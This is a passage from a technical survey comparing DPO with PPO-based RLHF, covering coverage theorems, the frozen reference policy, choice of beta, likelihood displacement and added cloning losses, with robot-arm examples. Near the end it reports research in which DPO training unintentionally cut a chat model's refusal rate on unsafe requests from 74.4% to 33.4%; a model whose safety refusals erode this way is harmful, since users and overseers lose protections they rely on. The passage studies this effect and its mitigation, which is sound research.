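A preference pair compares two behaviours but doesn't specify how often the policy should choose a third. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) shows the danger in an example with three actions. The reference policy takes each of the first two half the time and never takes the third, which for the robot arm might be throwing the block across the room. The only pair in the data prefers the first action to the second. If the new policy gives these two actions probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^{\beta})$, which is smallest when $b=0$, however small $a$ is. A policy that takes the first action 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore minimises the loss.

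RLHF can't end up with a policy that throws blocks, because its best policy never takes an action that the reference never takes. RLHF also samples from the policy throughout training, so if the policy begins to throw blocks, throws appear in the samples and the KL penalty rises. DPO compares the policy with the reference only on the actions in its pairs, and no pair contains a throw.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned this into a theorem about coverage. They say the reference covers a policy if no response is more than $C$ times as likely under the policy as under the reference. A guarantee for DPO requires the same limit $C$ to hold for every policy that training could produce. A guarantee for RLHF requires it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference, a much weaker condition.

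The theorem also depends on Song and colleagues' assumption that reward scores have a fixed limit. Without that limit, a reward model could give an unseen throw an enormous score, and RLHF would fail in the same way. Developers enforce such limits by clipping or normalising the scores, but nothing similar limits DPO's implicit reward.

These failures involve events of zero or vanishing probability, and Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, question whether they matter in practice. They then construct a more ordinary failure with three options whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The data cover the best option well but may contain only a single comparison with a poor one, and the judge happens to prefer the poor one. With a probability of at least 10%, DPO ends up more than 0.15 below the best achievable reward, and so does IPO. In a second example, the cloned policy is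 already the best available, and training on one unlucky judgement against its most likely option makes it worse. Their proofs concern offline methods, but a reward model fitted to the same unlucky pair would also overrate the poor option, so RLHF doesn't automatically avoid this problem.

Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on a made-up task with eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one wrong response, which was missing from the data, from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO found the right responses. Generalising beyond the pairs can also help. Song and colleagues give an example in which related responses share features, and DPO favours the best response although no pair contains it.

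If missing KL control is the problem, adding it should help. Song and colleagues tested this with hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which keeps the DPO loss on the stored pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh, unlabelled samples from the policy. On the Reddit summarisation task, using a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries 44% of the time with DPO and 50% with HyPO. The KL divergence from the reference policy fell from 69 to 49. HyPO still did worse than PPO had in earlier work, so KL control probably explains only part of PPO's advantage.

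### Reaching the optimum in practice

The results of early comparisons between DPO and PPO depended heavily on how well the researchers ran PPO. Xu and colleagues found three changes that improved PPO: normalising the estimates of how much better each response is than expected, using large batches, and slowly updating the reference model towards the policy instead of freezing it. With these changes, PPO beat DPO in all their tests on dialogue and programming, with models of up to 34 billion parameters. Their most striking result was that PPO solved 22.4% of a set of competition programming problems, but they compared this with 16.4% for AlphaCode, an older system that did not use DPO, so it is weak evidence about how PPO compares with DPO.

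*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared DPO and PPO across many datasets and tests, and varied the reward models and training prompts. Shi and colleagues cite its results as evidence that RLHF can outperform DPO when its reward model is good. They attribute DPO's lead in the original 2023 experiments to a weak reward model, but that can't explain why DPO also beat PPO with the true reward.

All these experiments changed both the training algorithm and the training data. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) separated the two by using the DPO loss for both methods. They fine-tuned Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, then trained an offline DPO policy and a separate reward model on the same human preferences. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and used the best and worst as a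 new preference pair. Both versions used the same starting model, settings and number of training steps.

Online training won by 10 to 12 percentage points, as judged by GPT-4o, and its lead stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the preference data. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human judgements. A second pass of offline DPO over the original pairs did not bring the same gain.

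### When judging is easier than generating

This result is puzzling because the labels on the fresh samples come from a reward model trained on the same preferences as the offline policy, so they add no new information about what people want. Swamy and colleagues prove that, if reward models and policies can express the same functions and training finds the exact optimum, training through a reward model gives the same policy as training directly on the preferences.

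Their explanation is that judging is often easier to learn than generating. Recognising a finished tower, for example, only requires checking that the red block rests on the blue one, while building it requires the right command for every camera image along the way. A network can learn the simple judgement from relatively few preferences, and online training then searches for a policy that scores well by that judgement. Offline DPO has to learn the more complicated policy directly from the same few preferences.

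Two observations fit this account. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. The explicit reward model was also more accurate than DPO's implicit reward on held-out pairs from the same source, although the two networks differed by only one added layer.

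The researchers then looked for tasks where the advantage of online training should disappear. In one, the models wrote two-word summaries, so generating a summary was hardly more complicated than judging one. Online training gained about one percentage point. In the other, the score counted how many words a summary shared, in order, with a particular human-written one. Judging by this score requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online training brought no improvement on this task.

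They also tested other explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, so the gain doesn't seem to come from having more samples. Online training still improved the offline policy when all the original pairs came from a single model, so the gain doesn't depend on a varied preference dataset either. Poor KL control may contribute, but both versions used the same form of regularisation. The evidence comes from one kind of task and fairly small models, and the researchers say they can't conclusively rule out the other factors. Still, the two experiments in which the gain vanished are hard to explain in any other way.

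### Online and iterative DPO

Swamy and colleagues used online DPO. The policy generates new responses, a reward model or another judge compares them, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs with the ordinary DPO loss. Developers usually call this iterative DPO if they repeat it in a few large rounds. Online DPO combines the fresh samples of RLHF with the simple loss of DPO, but generating and judging the responses adds back some of the work that DPO avoids.

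How close online DPO comes to RLHF depends on how the pairs are chosen. Shi and colleagues show that the online DPO loss approximates the RLHF objective when some pairs are drawn from the current policy and others from two altered copies, one pushed further from the reference and one pulled back towards it. The approximation gets worse as rewards grow, and in their experiments with GPT-2-large, RLHF's lead widened when they scaled the rewards up. If the reward model and the policy are equally limited, online DPO can beat both RLHF and offline DPO. But if only the policy is limited, online DPO sometimes does no better than offline DPO, even with well-chosen samples.

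Repeated rounds can also change the policy's training target. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies this with IPO because the formula for IPO's optimal policy separates the effect of the sampled responses from that of the reference policy. IPO scores a response by its average probability of being preferred to the sampled responses. When the policy itself generates those samples, each round changes the responses used for comparison in the next.

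### Choosing between the two

Offline DPO is most worth using when good judgements have already been collected and a reliable reward model would be hard to train. According to *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, DPO needs less computing, time and engineering effort than PPO. Its disadvantage should also be small for short decisions, such as choosing one of three grips, where the best policy is easy to find once the rewards are known.

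RLHF has the advantage when preferences are scarce, success is easy to recognise and the task takes many steps. Swamy and colleagues expect the benefit of online training to grow with the amount of planning a task requires, though they did not test this. Stacking blocks fits that description, but every fresh sample is a physical attempt that takes time and may end with a dropped block. Fresh samples may therefore be hardest to collect for a robot that could gain a lot from them.

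## What the frozen reference policy does

People usually describe the frozen copy of the clone as a safeguard that keeps the new policy close to the old one. That is only one of the four roles the clone has in DPO:

1. Training starts from the clone's parameters.
2. The frozen clone sets the zero point from which the implicit reward measures change.
3. Together with $\beta$, it acts as an anchor. A pair has less influence on training once the policy has moved far enough from the clone in the direction the judge preferred.
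4. It limits what the policy can learn, because behaviour that the reference never produces keeps a probability of zero in the ideal optimum.

The same network usually fills all four roles, but developers can start training from one policy and use another as the reference, or keep the starting policy and drop the reference.

The reference policy limits learning but doesn't rule out any action completely, because a softmax output never reaches exactly zero. How much a tiny probability limits learning depends on $\beta$. Suppose the cloned arm lifts the block away once in a million tries, and lifting has a reward 2 higher than the arm's usual action. With $\beta=1$, the ideal policy makes lifting about seven times as likely relative to the usual action, so lifting is still very rare. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor is nearly 500 million, and lifting becomes the usual action.

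### Why the reference stays frozen

The formula for the best policy holds for a given reference policy and value of $\beta$. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO relies on both staying fixed. If either changes during training, so does the best policy.

The reference policy is useful only if it lags behind the policy being trained, and freezing it ensures this. If developers replaced the reference with the current policy after every update, the implicit reward would always be zero, and every pair would keep its initial weight of 0.5 however well the policy had learned it. This is the unweighted training that made the summariser of Rafailov and colleagues break down.

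### Why the loss does not limit drift

In a preference pair, call the log-probability of the chosen action minus that of the rejected one the margin, $\Delta$. The policy in training has a margin $\Delta_\theta$ and the reference has a margin $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The weight of a pair in the DPO gradient is then

$$w=\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}-\Delta_\theta)\big)$$

As the policy's margin grows beyond the reference's, the weight on a pair shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative. The pair therefore keeps pushing the policy away from the reference, though more and more weakly. Only other pairs can push it back, such as those where judges preferred the other action. When the recorded judges all agree, no such pairs exist, which is why DPO overfits unanimous preferences.

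The DPO loss compares the new policy with the reference only on the preference pairs, because DPO never samples from the new policy. Song and colleagues prove that the new policy can therefore have an infinite KL divergence from the reference when the pairs cover only part of the possible behaviour, even though the loss is derived from an objective that penalises this divergence. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that a fixed dataset is unlikely to provide enough coverage for the strongest models.

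Even a real limit on KL divergence would allow large changes in rare behaviour, because the divergence is an average. If refinement raises an action's probability from one in a thousand to one in ten and shrinks the others in proportion, the divergence is only about 0.37. For a robot arm, a rare mishap could become a daily one.

### How strong the anchor should be

*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) reports the first careful experiments on the choice of $\beta$. The researchers refined two cloned language models of about 7 billion parameters, Tulu 2 and one from the Mistral family, on the UltraFeedback preferences. They scored the results with AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to about 800 instructions with GPT-4's own. The score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins, corrected for GPT-4's bias towards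 long answers. They also measured how often the refined Mistral model ranked held-out pairs correctly, both by its implicit reward and by its plain probabilities.

| $\beta$ | Mistral score | Correct by implicit reward (%) | Correct by probability (%) | Tulu 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refinement | 7.6 | – | 43.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 71.8 | 49.5 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 74.4 | 51.3 | 10.0 |
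| 0.02 | 16.1 | 74.6 | 54.4 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 75.1 | 60.5 | 7.9 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | 76.6 | 70.4 | collapsed |

Well-known models of the time used $\beta=0.1$, which kept both the Mistral model and Tulu 2 too close to the reference policy. But performance drops sharply not far below the best value. Halving that value lowered the Mistral model's score by nearly 4 points. As $\beta$ decreased, Tulu 2 fell below its unrefined score and then stopped producing usable text.

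The two accuracy columns differ because the implicit reward is measured relative to the reference policy. At $\beta=0.1$, the implicit reward favours the chosen response on about 72% of pairs, but the policy gives that response the higher probability on only half. Training has shifted the policy towards the chosen response on most pairs, but often not enough to reverse the clone's original ranking. Smaller values of $\beta$ close this gap, but the model that ranks responses best by probability does not write the best answers.

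Liu and colleagues examined individual tokens to find the cause of the collapse. When the constraint to the reference policy was weak, the probabilities of a small group of tokens changed enormously, with some tokens becoming about 22,000 times less likely on average. The token that ends a response had the largest drop in probability, so the answers grew longer. DPO adds up log-probabilities over the whole response, so the total can change modestly even when one token's probability changes drastically.

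Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, tried seven values of $\beta$ on models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families. For the two models they had trained themselves by behaviour cloning, the best value was 0.005, at which Tulu 2 had collapsed. This was the smallest value they tried, so a smaller one might have done better. For models that their developers had already tuned, the best values were 0.01 and 0.05. Developers therefore have to tune $\beta$ separately for each model and dataset.

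Lee and colleagues instead let $\beta$ vary from pair to pair. Their method, ε-DPO, estimates how the current policy would look if $\beta$ were slightly smaller or larger. It approximates a smaller $\beta$ by slightly amplifying the policy's differences from the reference, and a larger $\beta$ by slightly reducing them. Both estimates reuse outputs that DPO already computes. The method uses the smaller $\beta$ for a pair if the pair's margin grows steadily as $\beta$ falls, and the larger $\beta$ if the margin shrinks steadily. The average $\beta$ over the batch becomes the baseline for the next step.

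On an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, ε-DPO scored 46.4 on AlpacaEval 2, against 40.3 for ordinary DPO. On a Mistral model, it scored 35.6 against DPO's 26.8, but it hardly improved on DPO in Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts. Most of the comparison figures came from other groups' reports, so small differences mean little.

An earlier method, β-DPO, applies nearly the opposite rule. It uses a larger $\beta$ for pairs with a large implicit reward margin, while ε-DPO tends to do so for pairs with a small one. β-DPO also beat ordinary DPO, with a score of 43.4 on the same Llama model, so it remains unclear which pairs should get the larger $\beta$.

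### When the reference ranks a pair wrongly

Suppose the block hangs off-centre again, but this time the demonstrators were careless. The clone nudges left with probability 0.04 and lowers at once with probability 0.80, so the reference's margin is $\log(0.04/0.80)$, about $-3$. After some training with $\beta=1$, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.54, a margin of about $-1$. The arm still makes the mistake nearly three times as often as the correct move. But its margin is 2 higher than the reference's, so the weight of the pair has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12. Without a reference, the weight would be 0.73.

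Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, use these margins to illustrate what they call premature satisfaction. DPO updates the policy less on a pair because the policy has improved on the reference, even though the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. This can affect many pairs. On UltraFeedback, even a reference that had already been through preference training gave the rejected response the higher probability in about 45% of pairs. In some of these, the preferred response may have the lower probability only because it is longer, since every extra token lowers a response's total probability.

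Whether this is a fault depends on how much one trusts the clone. If 88% of judges prefer nudging left, the reward difference is 2, and the RLHF optimum for $\beta=1$ has a margin of $-3+2=-1$, so DPO has found the policy it was derived to find. The objective treats the clone's habits as evidence about good behaviour, and here that evidence outweighs the judges' preference. With $\beta=0.1$, the target margin would be 17, and the arm would almost always nudge left. In long texts, a small $\beta$ may not be enough to overcome the reference's margin, which is a sum over many tokens and can be very large.

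Yuan and colleagues propose Hybrid-DPO, a one-line change that replaces $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with zero wherever it is negative. The reference then has its usual effect on pairs that it ranks correctly and no effect on the others. With identical settings and a cloned Llama 3 model, Hybrid-DPO raised the share of held-out pairs that the policy ranked correctly by probability from 55.9% to 60.4%. Its answers beat DPO's in 56% of comparisons.

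The change can do harm when the labels are unreliable. If a tired judge marked the wrong action as better and the clone correctly favours the other one, ordinary DPO soon stops moving the policy toward the wrong action, while Hybrid-DPO continues. The researchers acknowledge that their method may amplify such noise. A clone of skilled demonstrators could well be more reliable than a hurried judge, in which case the anchor is worth keeping.

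### A reference that differs from the starting point

If the reference's zero point sometimes hinders learning, a better reference might help. Liu and colleagues tested this by starting training from the same two clones but using stronger models as references. These were a more capable Mistral model, which scored 20.6 on AlpacaEval 2, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which scored 34.4.

| Starting policy | Itself as reference | Stronger Mistral as reference | Llama 3 70B as reference |
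|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral clone | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tulu 2 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

Each clone improved only with the reference from its own model family (Tulu 2 is derived from Llama 2). With a reference from outside its family, Tulu 2 scored lower than it had before refinement. The researchers suggest that the clone and its reference must be similar enough, but they had no good way to measure similarity. The Mistral clone made the largest gain, but this is less impressive than it looks because the clone still scored slightly below its reference.

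Pan and colleagues' method, Pre-DPO, gets a stronger reference without an outside model. It refines the clone once, then goes back to the original clone and refines it again on the same pairs, with the policy from the first run as the reference. The second run therefore measures implicit rewards relative to that policy instead of the clone.

This changes which pairs have the most weight at the start of training. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the first round raised the margin of one pair by 20 and lowered that of another by 20. In the second round, those pairs start with weights of 0.88 and 0.12 instead of the usual 0.5. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs that the policy has already been able to learn, and less weight to pairs that conflict with the rest of the data.

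Across four models, Pre-DPO improved the AlpacaEval 2 score by 2.5 points on average. Extra training alone doesn't explain this. On a tuned Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, one pass of DPO scored 36.3 and two passes scored 35.2, while Pre-DPO scored 39.3 using the same amount of compute as two passes.

Another experiment divided the preference data into halves A and B and trained a reference on each. When the final training used half A, the score was 11.6 with the ordinary reference, 12.9 with the reference trained on B and 13.9 with the one trained on A. When it used half B, the three scores were within 0.3 points of each other. A reference trained on the same pairs as the final model seems to be the most useful, though most of the evidence for this comes from half A.

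### Moving the reference or dropping it

Trust-region DPO (TR-DPO) updates the reference during training, either by copying the current policy into it at intervals or by gradually blending the policy's parameters into it. When implicit reward margins become large, the loss is nearly flat, so pairs have almost no weight in the gradient. Moving the reference closer to the policy restores some of that weight, but it also weakens the constraint that keeps the policy close to the original clone.

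SimPO (simple preference optimisation) removes the reference from the loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|a_w|}\log\pi_\theta(a_w\mid s)-\frac{\beta}{|a_l|}\log\pi_\theta(a_l\mid s)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

Here $|a|$ is the number of tokens in a response and $\gamma$ is a target margin. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) explains the reasoning behind this objective: a model generates text from its own probabilities, so the average log-probability per token is a better training signal than a comparison with another model. The same paper uses the reference in an unusual way, keeping the DPO loss but adding a penalty on the response that the reference generates by always taking the most likely token, since this response may be poor.

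Yuan and colleagues compared these approaches on AlpacaEval 2. In the table, "cloned" means the researchers did the supervised fine-tuning themselves, and "tuned" means they started from the developer's finished model.

| Method | Reference | Mistral, cloned | Mistral, tuned | Llama 3, cloned | Llama 3, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Frozen | 22.6 | 35.1 | 24.3 | 40.9 |
| TR-DPO | Moving | 24.9 | 36.5 | 31.8 | 46.7 |
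| SimPO | None | 27.3 | 38.4 | 30.7 | 46.0 |
| Hybrid-DPO | Frozen, used selectively | 32.8 | 38.9 | 34.7 | 49.5 |

Ordinary DPO comes last in every column. But the figures for Hybrid-DPO include gains from two further improvements: a reference already trained with SimPO and an extra target margin. Without them, its average lead over DPO on the Llama models falls from 8.9 to 4.7 points.

SimPO's lead over DPO may come more from its division by length than from its lack of a reference policy. Pan and colleagues found that SimPO beat DPO on models they had cloned themselves, by 34.7 to 24.8 on Qwen2.5, but DPO was slightly ahead on tuned models. The cloned models trained on the original UltraFeedback pairs, whose chosen and rejected responses often differ a lot in length, while the tuned models trained on their own responses, which were more alike. Dividing by length would therefore matter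 less for the tuned models.

A more controlled test supports this reading. Liu and colleagues removed the reference from the DPO loss and retuned $\beta$, but changed nothing else. Without it, the Mistral model scored 12.8, compared with 16.3 for DPO, and its answers were twice as long. They prove that this loss corresponds to an RLHF objective that rewards randomness instead of closeness to the clone. In effect, the reference becomes a policy that picks every possible response equally often, which is a poor model of sensible text.

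ORPO, proposed by Hong, Lee and Thorne, also uses no reference policy. It adds a cloning loss on the chosen responses to the preference loss, and the cloning loss keeps the policy near good behaviour instead. ORPO had beaten a well-known DPO model that used $\beta=0.1$, but in a comparable setting it scored 14.7, below the 16.3 that Liu and colleagues reached using DPO with a better $\beta$.

These scores all measure the quality of answers to ordinary prompts, but the case for a frozen reference rests more on the damage training might do. Pan and colleagues report that SimPO brings a higher risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it learns new ones, and needs more carefully chosen settings to avoid it. Lee and colleagues measured how far different methods moved a small Gemma 2 model from its clone during dialogue training. Both versions of TR-DPO drifted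 further than DPO and ε-DPO, and they did not match ε-DPO's quality at the same distance from the clone. Moving the reference can improve a policy, but it also changes more of the clone's original behaviour.

### A reference only as broad as the demonstrations

The behaviour demonstrators happened to show during recording limits what a cloned policy can learn. Suppose an expert who has gripped a block badly lets go and grips it again 5% of the time. If ten demonstrations include a bad grip, there is a 60% chance that none shows a regrip. If none does, a clone that exactly reproduces the recorded frequencies gives regripping a probability of zero, and so does the ideal policy after refinement.

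*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can make a clone impossible to repair. In some tasks, if the dataset is too small, there is at least a 50% chance that no policy restricted to the clone's actions performs nearly as well as the demonstrator. Running the clone and observing the results doesn't help, because the clone never takes the missing action.

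The researchers add variety where the data are thin, because adding the same amount of random noise everywhere would restore the missing actions but also spoil situations that the clone handles well. In the simplest version, an action gets the probability $(k+1)/(T+A)$, where $T$ is the number of times the situation occurs in the demonstrations, $k$ is the number of times the action is taken in that situation, and $A$ is the number of possible actions. With three possible actions, an action that nobody demonstrated gets about 8% after ten examples and 0.1% after a thousand. Mixing a little of this distribution into the ordinary clone keeps standard cloning's theoretical performance guarantee and covers the demonstrator's actions much better.

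For real robots, the researchers train many networks on resampled versions of the demonstrations and measure how much the networks disagree in each situation. They then train the policy on the demonstrated actions, with noise added in proportion to that disagreement. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, the broader clone succeeded 24% of the time and the ordinary one 22%. The researchers then refined both by sampling several actions from the policy at each step and choosing the best with a value estimate learned from 2,000 trial runs. After this refinement, the broader clone succeeded 63% of the time and the ordinary one 36%.

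The same pattern appeared when a physical robot arm learned from ten demonstrations to put a toy corn cob into a pot. Refinement after 100 trial runs raised the ordinary clone's successes from 3 to 5 in 20 attempts, and the broader clone's from 7 to 13.

In a further test on a simulated lifting task, collecting the trial data with the ordinary clone and then choosing among the broader clone's actions worked as well as using the broader clone for both. The broader clone therefore helped mainly by offering more actions to choose from.

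None of these experiments used DPO, but choosing among a policy's own proposals can never produce an action that the policy doesn't propose. The same limit applies to DPO's ideal optimum, which gives zero probability to any action that has zero probability under the reference. Preference pairs offer one way round this in practice, because if a person's correction supplies the chosen action, DPO can raise that action's probability from a tiny value. But the policy then has to move a long way from its reference on that pair.

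### Pairs far from the starting checkpoint

The outcome may depend on where training starts. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked with an agent that answers questions about images by calling search tools over many rounds. Its demonstrations contained failed searches and needless checks. The researchers removed or merged these rounds in several ways, each of which produced preference pairs with the shortened trajectory as chosen and the original as rejected.

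They then ran DPO from two kinds of starting checkpoint. In the shared-base recipe, every run started from the same policy, cloned from the original trajectories. In the matched-base recipe, each run started from a policy cloned from the shortened trajectories that were the preferred examples in that run's pairs.

The most aggressive shortening method let a language model delete every round it considered redundant. Starting from the shared base, training on the resulting preference pairs diverged, and the agent exceeded its context limit. Starting from the matched base, training on the same pairs raised average accuracy over four question sets from 44.3% to 45.9%. The shared base had been trained to imitate the trajectories that the pairs marked as rejected, so preference training may have had to change it much more.

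The gentler shortening methods did not cause divergence. Starting from the shared base, they cut the number of messages per question by about half and the amount of text by more than three quarters. Average accuracy across the four sets changed by between $-2.3$ and $+0.5$ points, but on one set, a test of searching with images and text, accuracy fell by 4 to 11 points in all five runs.

The divergence may have causes other than distance from the clone. The most aggressive method produced 4,446 pairs, three to four times as many as the others, and its deletions sometimes removed facts that later rounds relied on. Cloning its shortened trajectories had already reduced accuracy from 48.4% to 44.3%, so even the successful matched run ended below the original clone. The starting checkpoint normally also serves as the reference, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the starting point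 from the effect of the reference.

Even so, when the preference pairs differ greatly from the original demonstrations, the result supports cloning the chosen behaviour before refining it, as Rafailov and colleagues did for their dialogue model. For the search agent, the matched base generally preserved accuracy better, while the shared base gave shorter and cheaper runs.

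## Falling probabilities and the added cloning loss

Cloning the chosen behaviour gives it a high probability, but the DPO stage that follows may lower that probability. The DPO loss falls as the margin between chosen and rejected behaviour grows, and the margin can grow while both probabilities shrink, as long as the rejected one shrinks faster. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this likelihood displacement and defined it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while training reduces the loss.

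In the off-centre block example, the reference policy assigns probability 0.2 each to nudging left (chosen) and lowering immediately (rejected). The remaining 0.6 goes to actions that appear in no preference pair. The table shows two policies that DPO might reach from this reference.

| Policy | Chosen | Rejected | Everything else | Loss on the pair, $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.693 |
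| With displacement | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.095 |
| Without displacement | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.095 |

Both refined policies make the chosen action ten times as likely as the rejected one, so their losses are equal. But with displacement, the arm makes the demonstrated move half as often as before, and the freed 0.29 of probability has moved to behaviour that nobody judged.

The last row shows what would happen if every action had its own adjustable score, or logit. DPO would raise the chosen action's logit, lower the rejected action's by the same amount and leave the others unchanged, so training on a single pair could never make the chosen action less likely. This guarantee doesn't hold in a real network, because the logits depend on shared parameters.

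### Why a controller has more to lose

In open-ended text, the freed probability may go to another wording of the same answer. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign, and call it catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse responses. They suspect it is often benign in general chat, since DPO usually improves chat models. Displacement seems to do more harm where only a few responses are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

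A cloned controller is closer to the mathematics case, because few commands keep the block on the tower and the demonstrated ones may be the only good ones the clone has learned. The loss of probability also compounds over the steps of a task. If a task needs the demonstrated action 100 times in a row, a policy that takes it with probability 0.99 succeeds 37% of the time, and one that takes it with probability 0.98 succeeds 13% of the time. Real arms tolerate small deviations, since a nudge of 9 millimetres may work as well as one of 10, but larger deviations cause covariate shift.

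### Why both probabilities fall

Cloning itself may cause part of the fall. A perfect clone of the chosen responses already gives them the highest average log-probability that any policy can, so any later change must lower that average. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports a version of this argument, in which the average log-ratio between the new policy and the reference equals a negative KL divergence. Cloning can't explain all of the fall, because Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models trained without the cloning stage.

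Pal and co-authors suggested in 2024 that displacement comes from pairs whose two responses differ in only a few tokens. In such a pair, the upward and downward pushes on the shared opening cancel exactly, and the pushes on later tokens largely cancel because the text before them is nearly the same. Razin and colleagues tested this by training models on groups of 512 pairs with different degrees of overlap. Overlap did not predict displacement, and the chosen responses became more likely in almost every group.

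They then showed that displacement can occur even with short responses and a single pair. They trained three language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to say whether they agreed with a statement, using one prompt and one pair of single-token answers at a time. The chosen answer's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every setting. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained most.

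The cause is how a language model scores tokens. Each token has a vector, and its logit depends on how well that vector matches the network's internal representation of the text so far. DPO moves this representation in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. In a simplified example, the token vectors are points on a line, with "Never" at $-1.5$, "No" at $-1$ and "Yes" at $+1$. If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, DPO moves the representation in the positive direction, which also favours "Yes". For every 0.5 that "No" gains on "Never" in log-odds, "Yes" gains 2 on "No".

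For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure called the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity). If $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the network's internal representations over the chosen and the rejected response, then

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

Pairs with a high score should cause the most displacement, and in tests on chat preferences the ranking by score exactly matched the ranking by measured fall in probability.

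Their most worrying experiment trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. The models wrote two replies to each request, and a judge marked refusals as better. Because the models were already fairly cautious, both replies were refusals for more than 70% of the requests, much like a choice between "No" and "Never". DPO cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% on the same requests it was trained to refuse. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead.

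In later work, Ren and Sutherland (2025) described a squeezing effect that determines where the freed probability goes. When training lowers one token's probability, the logits of the other tokens rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely of them gains most. After the chosen and rejected responses diverge, the rejected text receives only this downward push, so nothing offsets the squeeze there. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows the pattern in a small model, Pythia-410M. After the switch from cloning to DPO, both chosen and rejected responses lost probability, while outputs the model was already confident in gained it. In a cloned model, those outputs are its existing behaviours, good or bad.

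Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the DPO loss itself. The loss can also be derived from a weaker version of the RLHF objective, which penalises departures from the reference only on the responses in the pairs. With $t=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, each response contributes $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,t\log t$ to the penalty. This contribution is lowest at $t=1/e$, about 0.37, rather than at $t=1$. The contributions can't sum to less than zero over all possible responses, but they can over just two. The best policy for the weaker objective reduces both responses in a pair to 37% of their former probability or less, provided that some response outside the pair has at least as high a reward. A chosen action that started with probability 0.2 would end at 0.074 or below. The proof shows that the loss allows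 such a policy, but not that training will find it. Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses a penalty that is lowest at $t=1$, and it performed about as well as DPO on ordinary benchmarks.

### Adding a cloning term

The most common repair adds a behaviour-cloning loss on the chosen behaviour:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a_w\mid s)\big]$$

The cloning term distinguishes the two refined policies in the table. With $\lambda=1$, it adds 2.30 to the loss of the displaced policy and 0.71 to the loss of the other.

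Changing $\beta$ can't replace the cloning term. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) points out that $\beta$ changes how strongly each preference pair pushes the policy, whereas the cloning term changes the direction of the push. The paper also shows that the term follows from a cautious version of RLHF. Preference data contain little information about rare behaviour, so many reward functions fit them about equally well, and some of these give unreasonably high rewards to behaviour that nobody compared. Liu and colleagues therefore look for the policy that does best against an adversary, who picks a reward function that fits the preferences reasonably well but makes the policy score as low as possible relative to a baseline policy.

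Under some regularity conditions, one can let the adversary choose first. The policy's best response is then the familiar formula from the derivation of DPO, which achieves a value of $\beta\log Z(s)$. Subtracting the reward of a baseline action $a_0$ leaves

$$\beta\log Z(s)-r(s,a_0)=-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_0\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_0\mid s)}$$

The reference is fixed, so minimising this expression amounts to cloning the baseline's actions. The adversary's other objective, fitting the preferences, becomes the DPO loss. If the baseline consists of the chosen responses, the sum is the DPO loss plus a cloning term.

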